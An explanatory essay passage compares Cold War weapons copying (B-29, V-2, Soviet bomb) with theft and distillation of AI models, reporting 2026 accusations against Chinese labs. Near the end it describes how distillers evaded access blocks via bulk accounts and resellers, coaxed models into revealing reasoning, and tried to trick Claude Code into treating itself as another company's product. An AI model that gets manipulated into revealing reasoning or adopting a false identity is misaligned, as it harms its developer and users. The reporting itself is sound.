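Albring, the aerodynamics expert behind the G-4's shape, had the most to gain from claiming a share of the R-7. Yet in his memoir, *Gorodomlya Island*, he wrote that he was convinced the rocket that launched Sputnik was a genuine Soviet development, and said only that the Germans had "supported and helped." He finished the memoir in 1988 in East Germany, where the press treated talk of a German contribution as an insult to the Russians. That may have made him cautious, although the book came out only after German reunification. He also could not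 know what became of his designs, because Soviet officials took them away and never told him.

The same isolation helps explain why the West gave the Germans so much credit. *Lifting the veil on a secret life* (Siddiqi, 2008) explains that in the 1950s most Western knowledge of Soviet rocketry came from Germans who had gone home. They could describe their own work in detail but had seen almost nothing of Korolev's. A large CIA report of 1953 misspelled his name as "Korolov" and identified him only as a former deputy at Bleicherode.

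Physical resemblance is weak evidence of copying, because engineers with the same problem often find the same solution. The American Atlas missile dropped two of its three main engines in flight, just as the G-2 would have done, and nobody suggests its designers copied Gröttrup. Soviet ideas had also reached Germany. At Peenemünde, Soviet officers found a German edition of a book by Tsiolkovsky with von Braun's notes on almost every page. In the German air ministry's files, they found drawings of a secret missile that Tikhonravov had designed in the late 1930s.

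Decrees and minutes are good evidence of who received an assignment and who saw a design. They show that Korolev knew about the G-4 and that the Germans had no official part in the R-7, but they would not necessarily record an idea that a designer remembered from a visit to Gorodomlya Island. Irina Suslina, who studied under Albring, later gained access to the archive there. Its papers can establish what the Germans invented, but proof that the R-7 used it would have to come from the files of Korolev's or Glushko's bureau, such as a calculation for the boosters that cited the G-4. Zak notes that Russian sources have not confirmed Przybilski's claim about the cone, but he still believes that the German ideas influenced Soviet designers and sped up their work.

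### How much time the Germans saved

Estimates of the years saved are much rarer for the missile than for the atomic bomb. A CIA report concluded, without giving a figure, that German help produced results "in a much shorter time" but that the Soviet Union could eventually have done the work alone.

A rough comparison suggests that German work saved the Soviets a little less than three years early on. The Germans took about six years to get from their first plans for the V-2 in 1936 to a successful flight in October 1942. The Soviets took three years and three months from their arrival at the Mittelwerk factory in July 1945 to the first successful R-1 flight.

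The true saving could have been smaller, because Soviet engineers would have known that such a missile was possible and might have developed one faster than the Germans had. It could also have been larger, because they would have started with far weaker engines in a country ruined by the war. Either way, the saving came from captured hardware and German work between 1945 and 1947. The Gorodomlya designs probably saved much less. They may have saved some experiments by giving Korolev a second set of calculations to compare with his own, but work on the G-1 also took Soviet engineers away from the R-2.

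The time the V-2 saved early on may not all have carried over to the R-7, because Korolev might have skipped an intermediate missile if he had started later. But the R-7's suppliers had gained their experience on the R-1 and R-2, and the R-2 alone involved 24 research institutes and 90 factories. Without the V-2, these suppliers would probably not have been ready by 1957.

### The Atlas and von Braun's team

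The United States had von Braun, most of his leading engineers and their records, yet it first flew an intercontinental missile over its full range 15 months after the Soviet Union did.

| | R-7 | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Receives top priority | May 1954, from the government | May 1954, from the Air Force |
| First launch | 15 May 1957 | 11 June 1957 |
| First full-range flight | 21 August 1957 | 28 November 1958 |
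| Launch weight | 280 tons | About 120 tons |
| Warhead and casing | About 5.5 tons | About 1.5 tons |

Von Braun's team worked on shorter-range missiles for the US Army and did not design the Atlas, which Convair, a California aircraft company, built for the Air Force. The Atlas also owed something to German work, because the company that made its engines had begun by studying the V-2's engine. But the Air Force could not use von Braun's experience as directly as if he had worked on the missile himself. The comparison therefore shows that having the best German engineers did not guarantee the first intercontinental missile, but it does not show that they would have been of little use in building one.

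The gap is also smaller than it looks, because the two missiles first flew less than four weeks apart. The early Atlases were incomplete test versions that could not have flown the full distance, while the R-7 was already complete. It succeeded on its third flight, after a booster fire and an electrical fault had destroyed the first two.

The United States had less need to hurry. Convair had begun work on a long-range missile in 1946, but the Air Force canceled it the next year to save money. Mishin recalled that American bombers could already reach the Soviet Union from bases in Europe. Soviet bombers could not reach most of the United States and return. At a Kremlin meeting in 1947, Georgy Malenkov argued strongly for a missile that could cross the Atlantic. One participant remembered being told that funds would be unlimited.

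American officials underestimated this effort. In August 1952, after most of the Germans had left Gorodomlya, American, British and Canadian officials met in Ohio to consider the Germans' reports. According to Zak, the officials concluded that the Soviet Union might be able to hit any part of the United States with a warhead of about 3.6 tons by 1958, but only if it gave the project high priority. Convair's representative thought even that was "highly optimistic." The R-7 flew in 1957, a year earlier than that estimate, with a heavier warhead.

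Warhead weight influenced both programs. The Air Force gave the Atlas top priority only after American scientists predicted that they could make a hydrogen bomb light enough for a fairly small missile. The Soviet government did not wait for a light bomb. Korolev had first planned a missile of about 170 tons with a three-ton warhead, but in late 1953 the government told him to carry about 5.5 tons. Sakharov later wrote that this figure came from his own estimate for an enlarged version of his layered hydrogen bomb. Korolev redesigned the R-7 to carry that bomb, which KB-11 never tested.

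The heavy warhead made the R-7 harder to build, but it also made it far more powerful than the Atlas. In January 1958 von Braun's team used a modified Army missile to launch the first American satellite, which weighed 14 kilograms. That May an R-7 launched a satellite weighing 1,327 kilograms.

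## Why a stolen design is not enough to build the product

Soviet engineers had three complete B-29s, parts for perhaps 20 V-2s and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, yet copying each weapon took years. Sociologists, economists and political scientists have studied why so much work remains for someone who already has a design, and some have used the Soviet bomb as evidence.

### What bomb designers could not write down

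One explanation is that much of the necessary skill is never written down. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb designers rely heavily on such tacit knowledge. If every weapons laboratory closed for two generations, the drawings would survive but much of the skill might not, and later engineers would have to partly reinvent the bomb.

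Some physicists had expected the work at Los Alamos to be easy. The theorist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory, because he thought the bomb's design would be obvious once there was enough plutonium. The first plan provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the technical staff numbered about 3,000. Many of them worked on practical problems, such as casting explosives without bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium. The laboratory also hired an entomologist who was skilled at handling tiny samples.

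MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 percent of it. They relied on experience to judge when to trust the programs. A new designer with a background in the relevant physics needed about five years to become useful, and the country had about 50 good designers in the late 1980s. One of them had tried to put everything into a classified textbook but gave up because it was "too dynamic."

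Factories depended on this kind of judgment too. Workers preparing metal surfaces for bonding could tell by eye, better than any instrument could, when the last oxide was gone. At Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, designers of each weapon system received 150 to 200 requests a month to decide whether a nick or scratch on a part mattered.

Laboratory members who favored a ban on nuclear tests agreed with the designers about the role of judgment, and so did the computer specialists. This makes it less likely that the designers exaggerated that role because many of them opposed a ban, which would do more harm if computers could not replace experienced people. A better reason for caution is that nearly all the designers had worked on compact modern warheads, in which a small error can ruin the explosion, while a large, simple bomb like RDS-1 tolerates larger errors.

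### Bomb programs that started with a design

Older and simpler bombs were still hard to copy. British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain duplicate the American bomb without repeating the laboratory's work, but none of them knew how to make the crucibles for plutonium. The British explosive charges shrank unevenly in the molds, and workers filled the gaps with adhesive tape. The British also changed the core twice, at first because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. In 1944 they had planned an atomic research establishment of fewer than 400 people, but by 1952 more than 1,000 were working on the weapon alone.

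According to American officials, Pakistan later received the detailed design of a bomb that China had already tested, but still needed several years to master implosion. One official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try." Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but by 1991, after about 15 years of work, it had no finished design. MacKenzie and Spinardi attribute this largely to a shortage of skilled people, although an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed Iraq's likely source of plutonium.

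Their dates for the first five nuclear powers show that every later program took longer than the original:

| Country | Program begins | First atomic bomb | First hydrogen bomb | Years to atomic bomb | Years from atomic to hydrogen bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 1952 | 3 | 7 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 1953 | 4 | 4 |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 1957 | 5 | 5 |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 1968 | 5 | 8 |
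| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 1967 | 9 | 3 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because each country also had to produce its own uranium-235 or plutonium. The 1949 Soviet test had to wait for plutonium, so its date doesn't show how hard the design was to copy. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem. They also acknowledge that each later country's first test seems to have succeeded, which counts against the view that bomb-making skill can pass only from person to person. Most countries moved from the atomic to the hydrogen bomb faster than the United States had, so tacit knowledge may matter less for that step.

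The work at KB-11, the Soviet design laboratory, is evidence that a stolen design is not enough to build a bomb. When Khariton asked for 70 people, someone asked him why he needed so many, but he ended up needing many times that number. The designers took more than three years to turn Fuchs's description into a bomb that was ready for its plutonium. In 1948 the laboratory brought in General N. L. Dukhov, an experienced mechanical engineer, because its scientists knew too little about production.

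But some of that work was due to secrecy and doubts about the stolen papers, not missing skills. Most of KB-11's designers did not know they were copying a design. Kurchatov and Khariton hid the source from them and had them repeat the calculations, partly to check that the papers were genuine. A team with the same skills would have had less to do if it had trusted the papers and been able to read them.

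### Research as preparation for copying

Stolen papers are also useless until someone understands them. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) gave that name to a company's ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mostly on what the company already knows. They drew on psychology research, including an experiment in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal, another programming language.

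On this view, research has two products. It yields discoveries, and it also prepares people to use the discoveries of others:

new knowledge = own research + absorptive capacity × outside knowledge

Suppose 100 units of useful outside knowledge are available. A company that does 10 units of research and can absorb a tenth of that knowledge gains 10 + 10 = 20 units. If it does 30 units of research and can absorb half, it gains 30 + 50 = 80. This invented example shows why leaks from competitors might encourage a company to do more research. Economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research, because rivals would share the benefits of a company's work.

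Cohen and Levinthal tested the idea on 1,719 business units of American manufacturers, using data from 1975 to 1977. They reasoned that basic science is harder to apply than applied science because it isn't tailored to a company's needs, so companies that depend on it should do more research to keep up. Research managers had rated the relevance of 11 sciences to their industries on a seven-point scale. Each extra point for a basic science was associated with research spending that was higher by about 0.19 percent of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with spending that was lower by 0.08 percent of sales. In chemicals and electrical equipment, companies did more research where their rivals' knowledge leaked more freely.

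This evidence is indirect, because the test measured what companies spent, not how well they absorbed outside knowledge. But the Soviet atomic project fits the theory well. The MAUD report lay unused until it reached Kurchatov, who could judge the physics. He was what Cohen and Levinthal call a gatekeeper, someone who follows outside developments and translates them for colleagues. They warn that a gatekeeper achieves little unless those colleagues also know the field, and Kurchatov could take his questions to physicists who had been studying fission since before the war.

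The theory's claim about hiring fits the Soviet case less well. Cohen and Levinthal doubted that a company could simply buy absorptive capacity by hiring, because newcomers do not know its methods and needs. The German rocket engineers on Gorodomlya Island support this, since they had almost no contact with Soviet industry and nobody built the missiles they designed. But at Elektrostal, Nikolaus Riehl and 13 other Germans were making uranium metal for the first reactor within about a year. They had their own equipment and ran the work instead of advising from a distance.

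Cohen and Levinthal also suggested that a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never get back in. At the end of the war, Soviet rocket engines were less than a tenth as powerful as the V-2's, yet the Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile 12 years later. Unlike a company, the Soviet government did not have to persuade owners that the spending needed to catch up was justified.

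### Battleships and stealth fighters

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea and Mauro Gilli write that Stalin's Soviet Union, like imperial Germany and Japan, could easily imitate foreign weapons. They argue that weapons have since become so complex that copying the best ones no longer saves much time or money.

By one count, a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible problems can grow faster than the number of parts, because any two parts might interfere with each other. There are about 125,000 pairs among 500 parts and about 45 billion among 300,000. In most pairs the parts never affect each other, but engineers have to find the pairs in which they do. Software has also grown faster than the number of parts, from 1,000 lines in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35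 of 2015.

Gilli and Gilli argue that complex technology is harder to copy for two reasons. An imitator needs an advanced industry of its own before it can use the plans, and more of the know-how is tacit and spread across whole organizations. In War on the Rocks, they quoted former defense secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

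Britain completed HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made earlier ones obsolete, in 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship by 1909. China has tried to match the American F-22 stealth fighter since the 1990s. It could get information much more easily than Germany had, through global trade and more cyber espionage than any other country, but by 2018 it had not succeeded. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) said that China lagged in stealth, engines and aerospace software. It noted that a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter.

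Germany already had one of the world's most advanced industries in 1906, while China in the 1990s was starting far behind the United States. China might have struggled for that reason even if fighters had stayed simple. Comparing only these two cases therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the weapon's complexity and how much from the country's starting position.

*Correspondence* (2019) contains replies by Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh to Gilli and Gilli's article, along with Gilli and Gilli's answer. Horowitz, one of the scholars the article had criticized, had written that particular technologies are not hard to copy, and that military technology could become easier to steal as it drew more on commercial products. That may be true of a cheap drone made from commercial parts but not of a stealth fighter, so the dispute depends a good deal on which weapons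 are being discussed.

The Soviet Union did not copy foreign weapons easily. Copying the B-29 occupied more than 900 factories and institutes, and the R-1 took more than four years even with German help. The B-29 had about 105,000 parts, which seems to exceed the Gillis' figure for the 1950s, although people may count parts differently. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that work at Los Alamos in the 1940s already depended on tacit knowledge. Copying was therefore difficult before weapons became more complex, though complexity may have made it harder.

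### What East German spies were worth

Most of these arguments rest on a few cases. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, had far more data because the archives of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had opened to researchers. For each industry, they compared the flow of reports from informants in the West between 1970 and 1989 with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany. They measured total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labor and capital.

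The productivity gap between East and West Germany narrowed more in industries that received more information from espionage. Without espionage, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been an estimated 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. *Fact of the Week* (2020), published by the think tank ITIF, reported from an earlier version of the study that West Germany was 3.6 times as productive as East Germany. Together, the two figures imply that spying raised East German productivity from about 24 percent of the West German level to about 28 percent.

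East German spying brought a large gain for its cost, though most of the gap remained. ITIF put the cost of the spying at €11 million and the benefit at €5.8 billion, a return of more than 500 to 1. The €11 million almost certainly excludes what East German factories spent to use the information.

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random. An industry the government favored may have received more money and machinery as well as more stolen information, so Glitz and Meyersson could have attributed the effects of investment to spying. Their result held when they added several other measures of technology transfer to their calculations, which weakens the objection but does not remove it.

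Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality reports, a pattern that also fits the Soviet atomic project. Kurchatov received thousands of pages, but the warning that a gun-type plutonium bomb would fail may have saved more time than almost all the rest.

### Does complexity make copying harder?

The East German figures seem to contradict Gilli and Gilli. Electronics was among East Germany's most complex industries, yet ITIF reports that espionage raised its productivity by 41 percent. Glitz and Meyersson also found larger gains in industries that were closer to the West German level.

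But the two studies measured different things. Gilli and Gilli asked whether a country could match the best weapon in the world, and a 41 percent gain may still fall short of that. An electronics factory can become much more productive and still make worse computers than its Western rivals. The larger gains near the frontier also fit Cohen and Levinthal's argument, since those industries had engineers who could understand the reports.

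A fixed design is also easier to copy than one that keeps changing. MacKenzie and Spinardi point out that a bomb program can now buy computers and machines that the first ones lacked, so the bomb of 1945 gets easier to build over time. The best fighter does not, because its makers keep improving it. Soviet engineers had this problem even with simpler machines. The Tu-4 was a good copy of the B-29, but by the time bomber units had it in numbers, jet fighters had made both aircraft obsolete.

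### Does stolen knowledge replace research?

Cohen and Levinthal's theory implies that a country with good spies should do more research, so that it can make better use of what they steal. Glitz and Meyersson found that in East Germany espionage tended to crowd out the country's own research and development. Both can be right, because a manager who expects the Stasi to deliver a design has less reason to pay for developing one, even if cutting research leaves his engineers less able to use the next stolen design. That damage would take years to appear, so it may not have been visible before East Germany ceased to exist in 1990.

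In the Soviet atomic program, stolen papers often led to more research. Fuchs's 1948 papers prompted the government to set up the group in which Sakharov invented the layered bomb. But copying displaced some Soviet designs, including Tupolev's own bomber and, for a time, a better atomic bomb. In both cases the copy needed the same engineers as the original work, and although Stalin could pay for another group of theorists, he had no other designer like Tupolev.

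## Stolen and distilled AI models

Soviet industry needed more than 900 factories and institutes to copy the B-29, but anyone who obtains an AI model's file can copy it in an afternoon. The file contains the model weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. Even without the file, a competitor can steal the methods behind a model, or use the model as a customer and train its own on the answers. A competitor that reaches a result soon after the leader by using what the leader has shown or lost is called a fast follower.

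### Methods, weights and outputs

Training methods include computer code, ways of choosing and preparing data, and many settings that engineers found by trial and error. Like Fuchs's papers, they are useful only to someone who can carry them out, and a thief still needs chips and electricity. But good methods produce the same result with fewer chips. If each year's improvements cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 3.2, stealing two years of secret improvements would help a rival about as much as having ten times as many chips (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

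Model weights are more like the interned B-29s, because they are a finished, working product. A thief who steals them avoids the whole cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. A model of one trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Running it requires loading those numbers into the memory of specialized chips. If each chip holds 200 gigabytes, one copy needs at least five chips, and serving millions of users would take many thousands.

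The thief can also adapt a stolen model by training it further. But the weights come without the training data or code, and nobody can work out from the weights alone how the developer produced them. Tupolev's engineers had a similar problem when they copied the B-29, because its parts did not show how Boeing had treated the alloys. They and their suppliers learned a great deal by solving it, and this helped Soviet industry build its next bombers. A thief can copy a model file without solving such problems, and so would not gain the same experience.

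The closest Soviet parallel to collecting a model's outputs is the purchase of the Nene jet engine, which Rolls-Royce sold to the Soviet Union without the right to manufacture it. A follower that collects a model's answers gets examples of what the model can do, but must then train its own model to do the same. That requires chips and a model that is already capable.

| What the follower takes | What it saves | What it still needs |
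|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Failed experiments and some computing | Chips, power, data and engineers who understand the methods |
| Model weights | All the training of that model | Chips and power to run it, and the skill to build the next one |
| Model outputs | Much of the work of producing training examples, and some research | A capable model of its own, chips and power, and continued access to the stronger model |

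### How distillation works

Training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. Engineers call the stronger model the teacher and the other the student. The student has usually been through general training on a huge body of text. Its developers then do the following:

1. They collect questions about the skill they want, such as programming problems.
2. They send the questions to the teacher and save its answers.
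3. They discard the bad answers. They can run a computer program to see whether it works, but they may need another model to score an essay.
4. They train the student to produce the answers that remain.

*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (Reuters, in AsiaOne, 2026) describes a small example. In 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, a model from the American company OpenAI. They translated the answers with another OpenAI model, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

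In the last step, the training software uses the fact that a language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The software adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's answer more probable. If *x* is the question and *y*₁ to *y*ₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, it tries to minimize:

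loss = −[ln p(*y*₁ | *x*) + ln p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + ln p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Here *p* is the probability the student assigns to a token, given the question and the preceding part of the answer. Suppose the question is why a bridge collapsed, and the teacher answered "metal fatigue." If the student gives "fatigue" a probability of 20 percent after "metal," that token adds −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 50 percent, the token adds only 0.69.

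Distillation can also pass on the teacher's mistakes, much as Fuchs's papers passed on an American design for a hydrogen bomb that would not have worked. Developers can catch many of these mistakes in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but fewer in subjects where an expert has to judge it.

### Why text gives less than probabilities

The text of an answer shows which token the teacher produced, but not what else it might have produced. In the bridge example, the teacher's probabilities might have been:

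| Next token after "metal" | Teacher's probability | What the text shows |
|---|---|---|
| fatigue | 60% | This token appeared |
| corrosion | 30% | Nothing |
| All others | 10% | Nothing |

Developers who can see the teacher's probabilities, *q*, can train the student to match all of them at once. At each position they minimize:

loss = −Σ *q*(*v*) ln *p*(*v*)

The sum covers every possible token *v*. The developers can use a single example to teach the student that "corrosion" is also a reasonable answer, half as likely as "fatigue". If they have only the text, they have to treat *q* as 100 percent for "fatigue" and zero for everything else.

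If the developers could collect unlimited answers to the same question, the two methods would give the same result, because "corrosion" would appear in 30 percent of the answers. But collecting many answers is expensive. With 100 answers, the typical error in estimating the 60 percent figure would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about five percentage points, and a long answer has thousands of positions, each with its own probabilities. Companies that sell access to their best models generally provide the text and at most a few of the probabilities.

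Someone who steals a model's weights can calculate all of its output probabilities, as often as they like, without the owner noticing. They could use these probabilities to train a smaller student model that runs on fewer chips. A thief who is short of chips might therefore get more use out of the stolen model by distilling it than by running it.

A teacher model's text is more useful for training a student model when it includes the teacher's reasoning. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer a hard question, which gives the student many intermediate steps to imitate instead of one result. Distillers so try to get models to reveal this reasoning, a tactic that three US security agencies described in a 2026 advisory.

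### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In late June it accused a fourth, Alibaba, in a letter to US senators, according to *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives the breakdown for the first three companies.

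| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Part of the 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Part of the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |

Alibaba's total averages about 1,160 exchanges per account, or about 14 a day over the campaign's roughly 12 weeks. A busy programmer could easily match that rate, so Anthropic would have had trouble spotting such accounts by examining them one at a time.

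According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House of Representatives committee. It said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs.

On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement."

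The agencies also described how the companies got access. The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used gray-market resellers known as "transfer stations," which concealed where the requests came from. If a provider blocked one route, the companies' software switched to another. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

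Two days later, in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic reported on the cases it had disrupted since December. According to ThePrint, it named seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, and again described Alibaba's campaign as the largest. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that Anthropic also accused some of the labs of passing their Chinese users' data to Claude for distillation.

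Anthropic can count requests and trace accounts, but it cannot see how a company uses the answers. It also competes with the companies it accuses. The best evidence of how people use the answers comes from the Chinese documents Reuters reviewed, because in many of them the researchers describe their own work. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), more than 80 papers and patents show military researchers training systems on OpenAI and Anthropic outputs. Similarly, the engines Britain sold as a commercial product led to the engines of the MiG-15s in Korea.

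The advisory's errors are a reason not to rely on it for details, but they do not refute its main accusation, which the companies' own logs support. The agencies say DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, months before either American model came out. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, which is still too late for their dates. Their list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away.

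The number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were less than 1 percent of the February total but 30 times the Shanghai researchers' 5,000.

As a defense, the agencies recommended that companies share information with each other and watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits. They also suggested subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the answers would be less useful for training. The British had a similar idea in 1948, when they planned to contaminate the calcium for the Soviet uranium plant with boron. An AI company that tried this could give bad answers to honest customers. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies already test for such measures, as Kurchatov checked the stolen papers for fabrications.

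### The Chinese defense

US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026 and warned that some of the activity could amount to intellectual property theft. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft but made no firm commitments. Caixin reported that after the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry said the American accusations had no basis in fact or law.

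Tian Feng, who formerly headed a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also called distillation a common way to make models smaller. He told the state-run Global Times that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal in itself. Anthropic distills its own models to make cheaper versions. The American complaint is that the companies distilled American models without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic says the companies used fraudulent accounts and broke its regional restrictions. The fact that distillation is common does not answer that complaint, but breaking a company's terms of use is not necessarily theft. The Soviet Union bought its Nene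 jet engines legally before copying them.

### Main cause or one factor among several

American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one factor, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

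Neither side has given a calculation. As with the Soviet bomb, nobody can observe what the Chinese companies would have achieved without American outputs. AI researchers could come closer to an answer than historians can, because they could train two copies of the same model, one with the distilled examples and one without, and compare them. A Chinese lab that did this would have little reason to publish the result.

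Cost is also disputed. DeepSeek's widely quoted figure of $5.6 million for training V3 made Chinese engineers look extraordinarily efficient. The agencies call it misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. But the figure only ever covered the computing for V3's final training, so it also left out salaries and earlier experiments, as a similar figure for an American model would.

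Distillation is unlikely to explain everything, because it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities and does not remove the need for advanced chips, as AsiaOne notes. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it appeals to companies with few chips because they can train on the answer to one expensive query again and again. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Something similar seems to have happened in East Germany, where espionage tended to displace domestic research.

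Distillation also helps most with the abilities that developers add after general training, such as solving problems step by step or using software tools. If each of Alibaba's 29 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, they would total 29 billion tokens, about 0.2 percent of the 14.8 trillion used in V3's general training. A Chinese lab still has to do the general training with its own chips.

### How far followers trail

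The best measurements of the gap compare proprietary models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Most leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this comparison shows roughly how far Chinese companies trail, though some American companies also release weights and some Chinese companies do not.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the score of each major open-weight model on an index that combines many tests. He then looked for the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. The number of days between that date and the release of the weights is the lag:

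| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind when the weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta, United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon, United States | 175 |

On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, now scored 368. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because the model stayed the same. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly notes that the gap resets with every release cycle.

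Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, gives somewhat longer lags. It cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. Its own estimate, 4.4 months, uses data from METR, an organization that rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. In Mozilla's analysis, the task length for proprietary models doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means they can handle tasks this many times as long:

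2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

Mozilla also found that task lengths for open-weight models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, the open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months. But this extrapolation could easily be wrong, because passing the leader may be much harder than approaching it for a follower that depends on the leader's outputs.

All these figures depend on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring models from different years with one set of benchmarks, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. They also note that DeepSeek-R1 scored well but hardly anyone used it for economically valuable work, while Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that customers pay for. Raschka reduced the problem by choosing an index designed for comparisons over time.

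The true gap between the companies may be larger, since the leaders could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

Raschka's figures are also relevant to the dispute over distillation. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, before the campaigns that the agencies describe, and was only 71 days behind. This suggests that a well-funded follower could get close without such campaigns, though Meta had far better access to chips than a Chinese company. Amazon, which also has plenty of chips, trailed Moonshot by about three months in December 2026. Moonshot may have been ahead because it had trained on Anthropic's outputs. The agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. But Moonshot may also have better engineers, and a comparison of two companies is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

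By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, and Cloutier and colleagues were already discussing Kimi K3 on 21 August. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot had at most about ten weeks to collect Fable 5's answers, train on them and release the model. Tupolev's team needed 23 months to fly its first copy of the B-29.

### One theft or a steady supply

A simple example shows how quickly stolen weights lose their value. Suppose a follower steals the leader's best model and closes the gap completely. After that it has to make its own progress, and it advances at 70 percent of the leader's pace because it has fewer chips and less experience. After 12 months it has made as much progress as the leader made in 8.4, so it is 3.6 months behind:

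gap = (1 − 0.7) × 12 = 3.6 months

The 70 percent is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Months after the theft | Gap at 50% of the leader's pace | Gap at 70% | Gap at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 months | 1.8 months | 0.6 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 1.2 months |
| 24 | 12 months | 7.2 months | 2.4 months |

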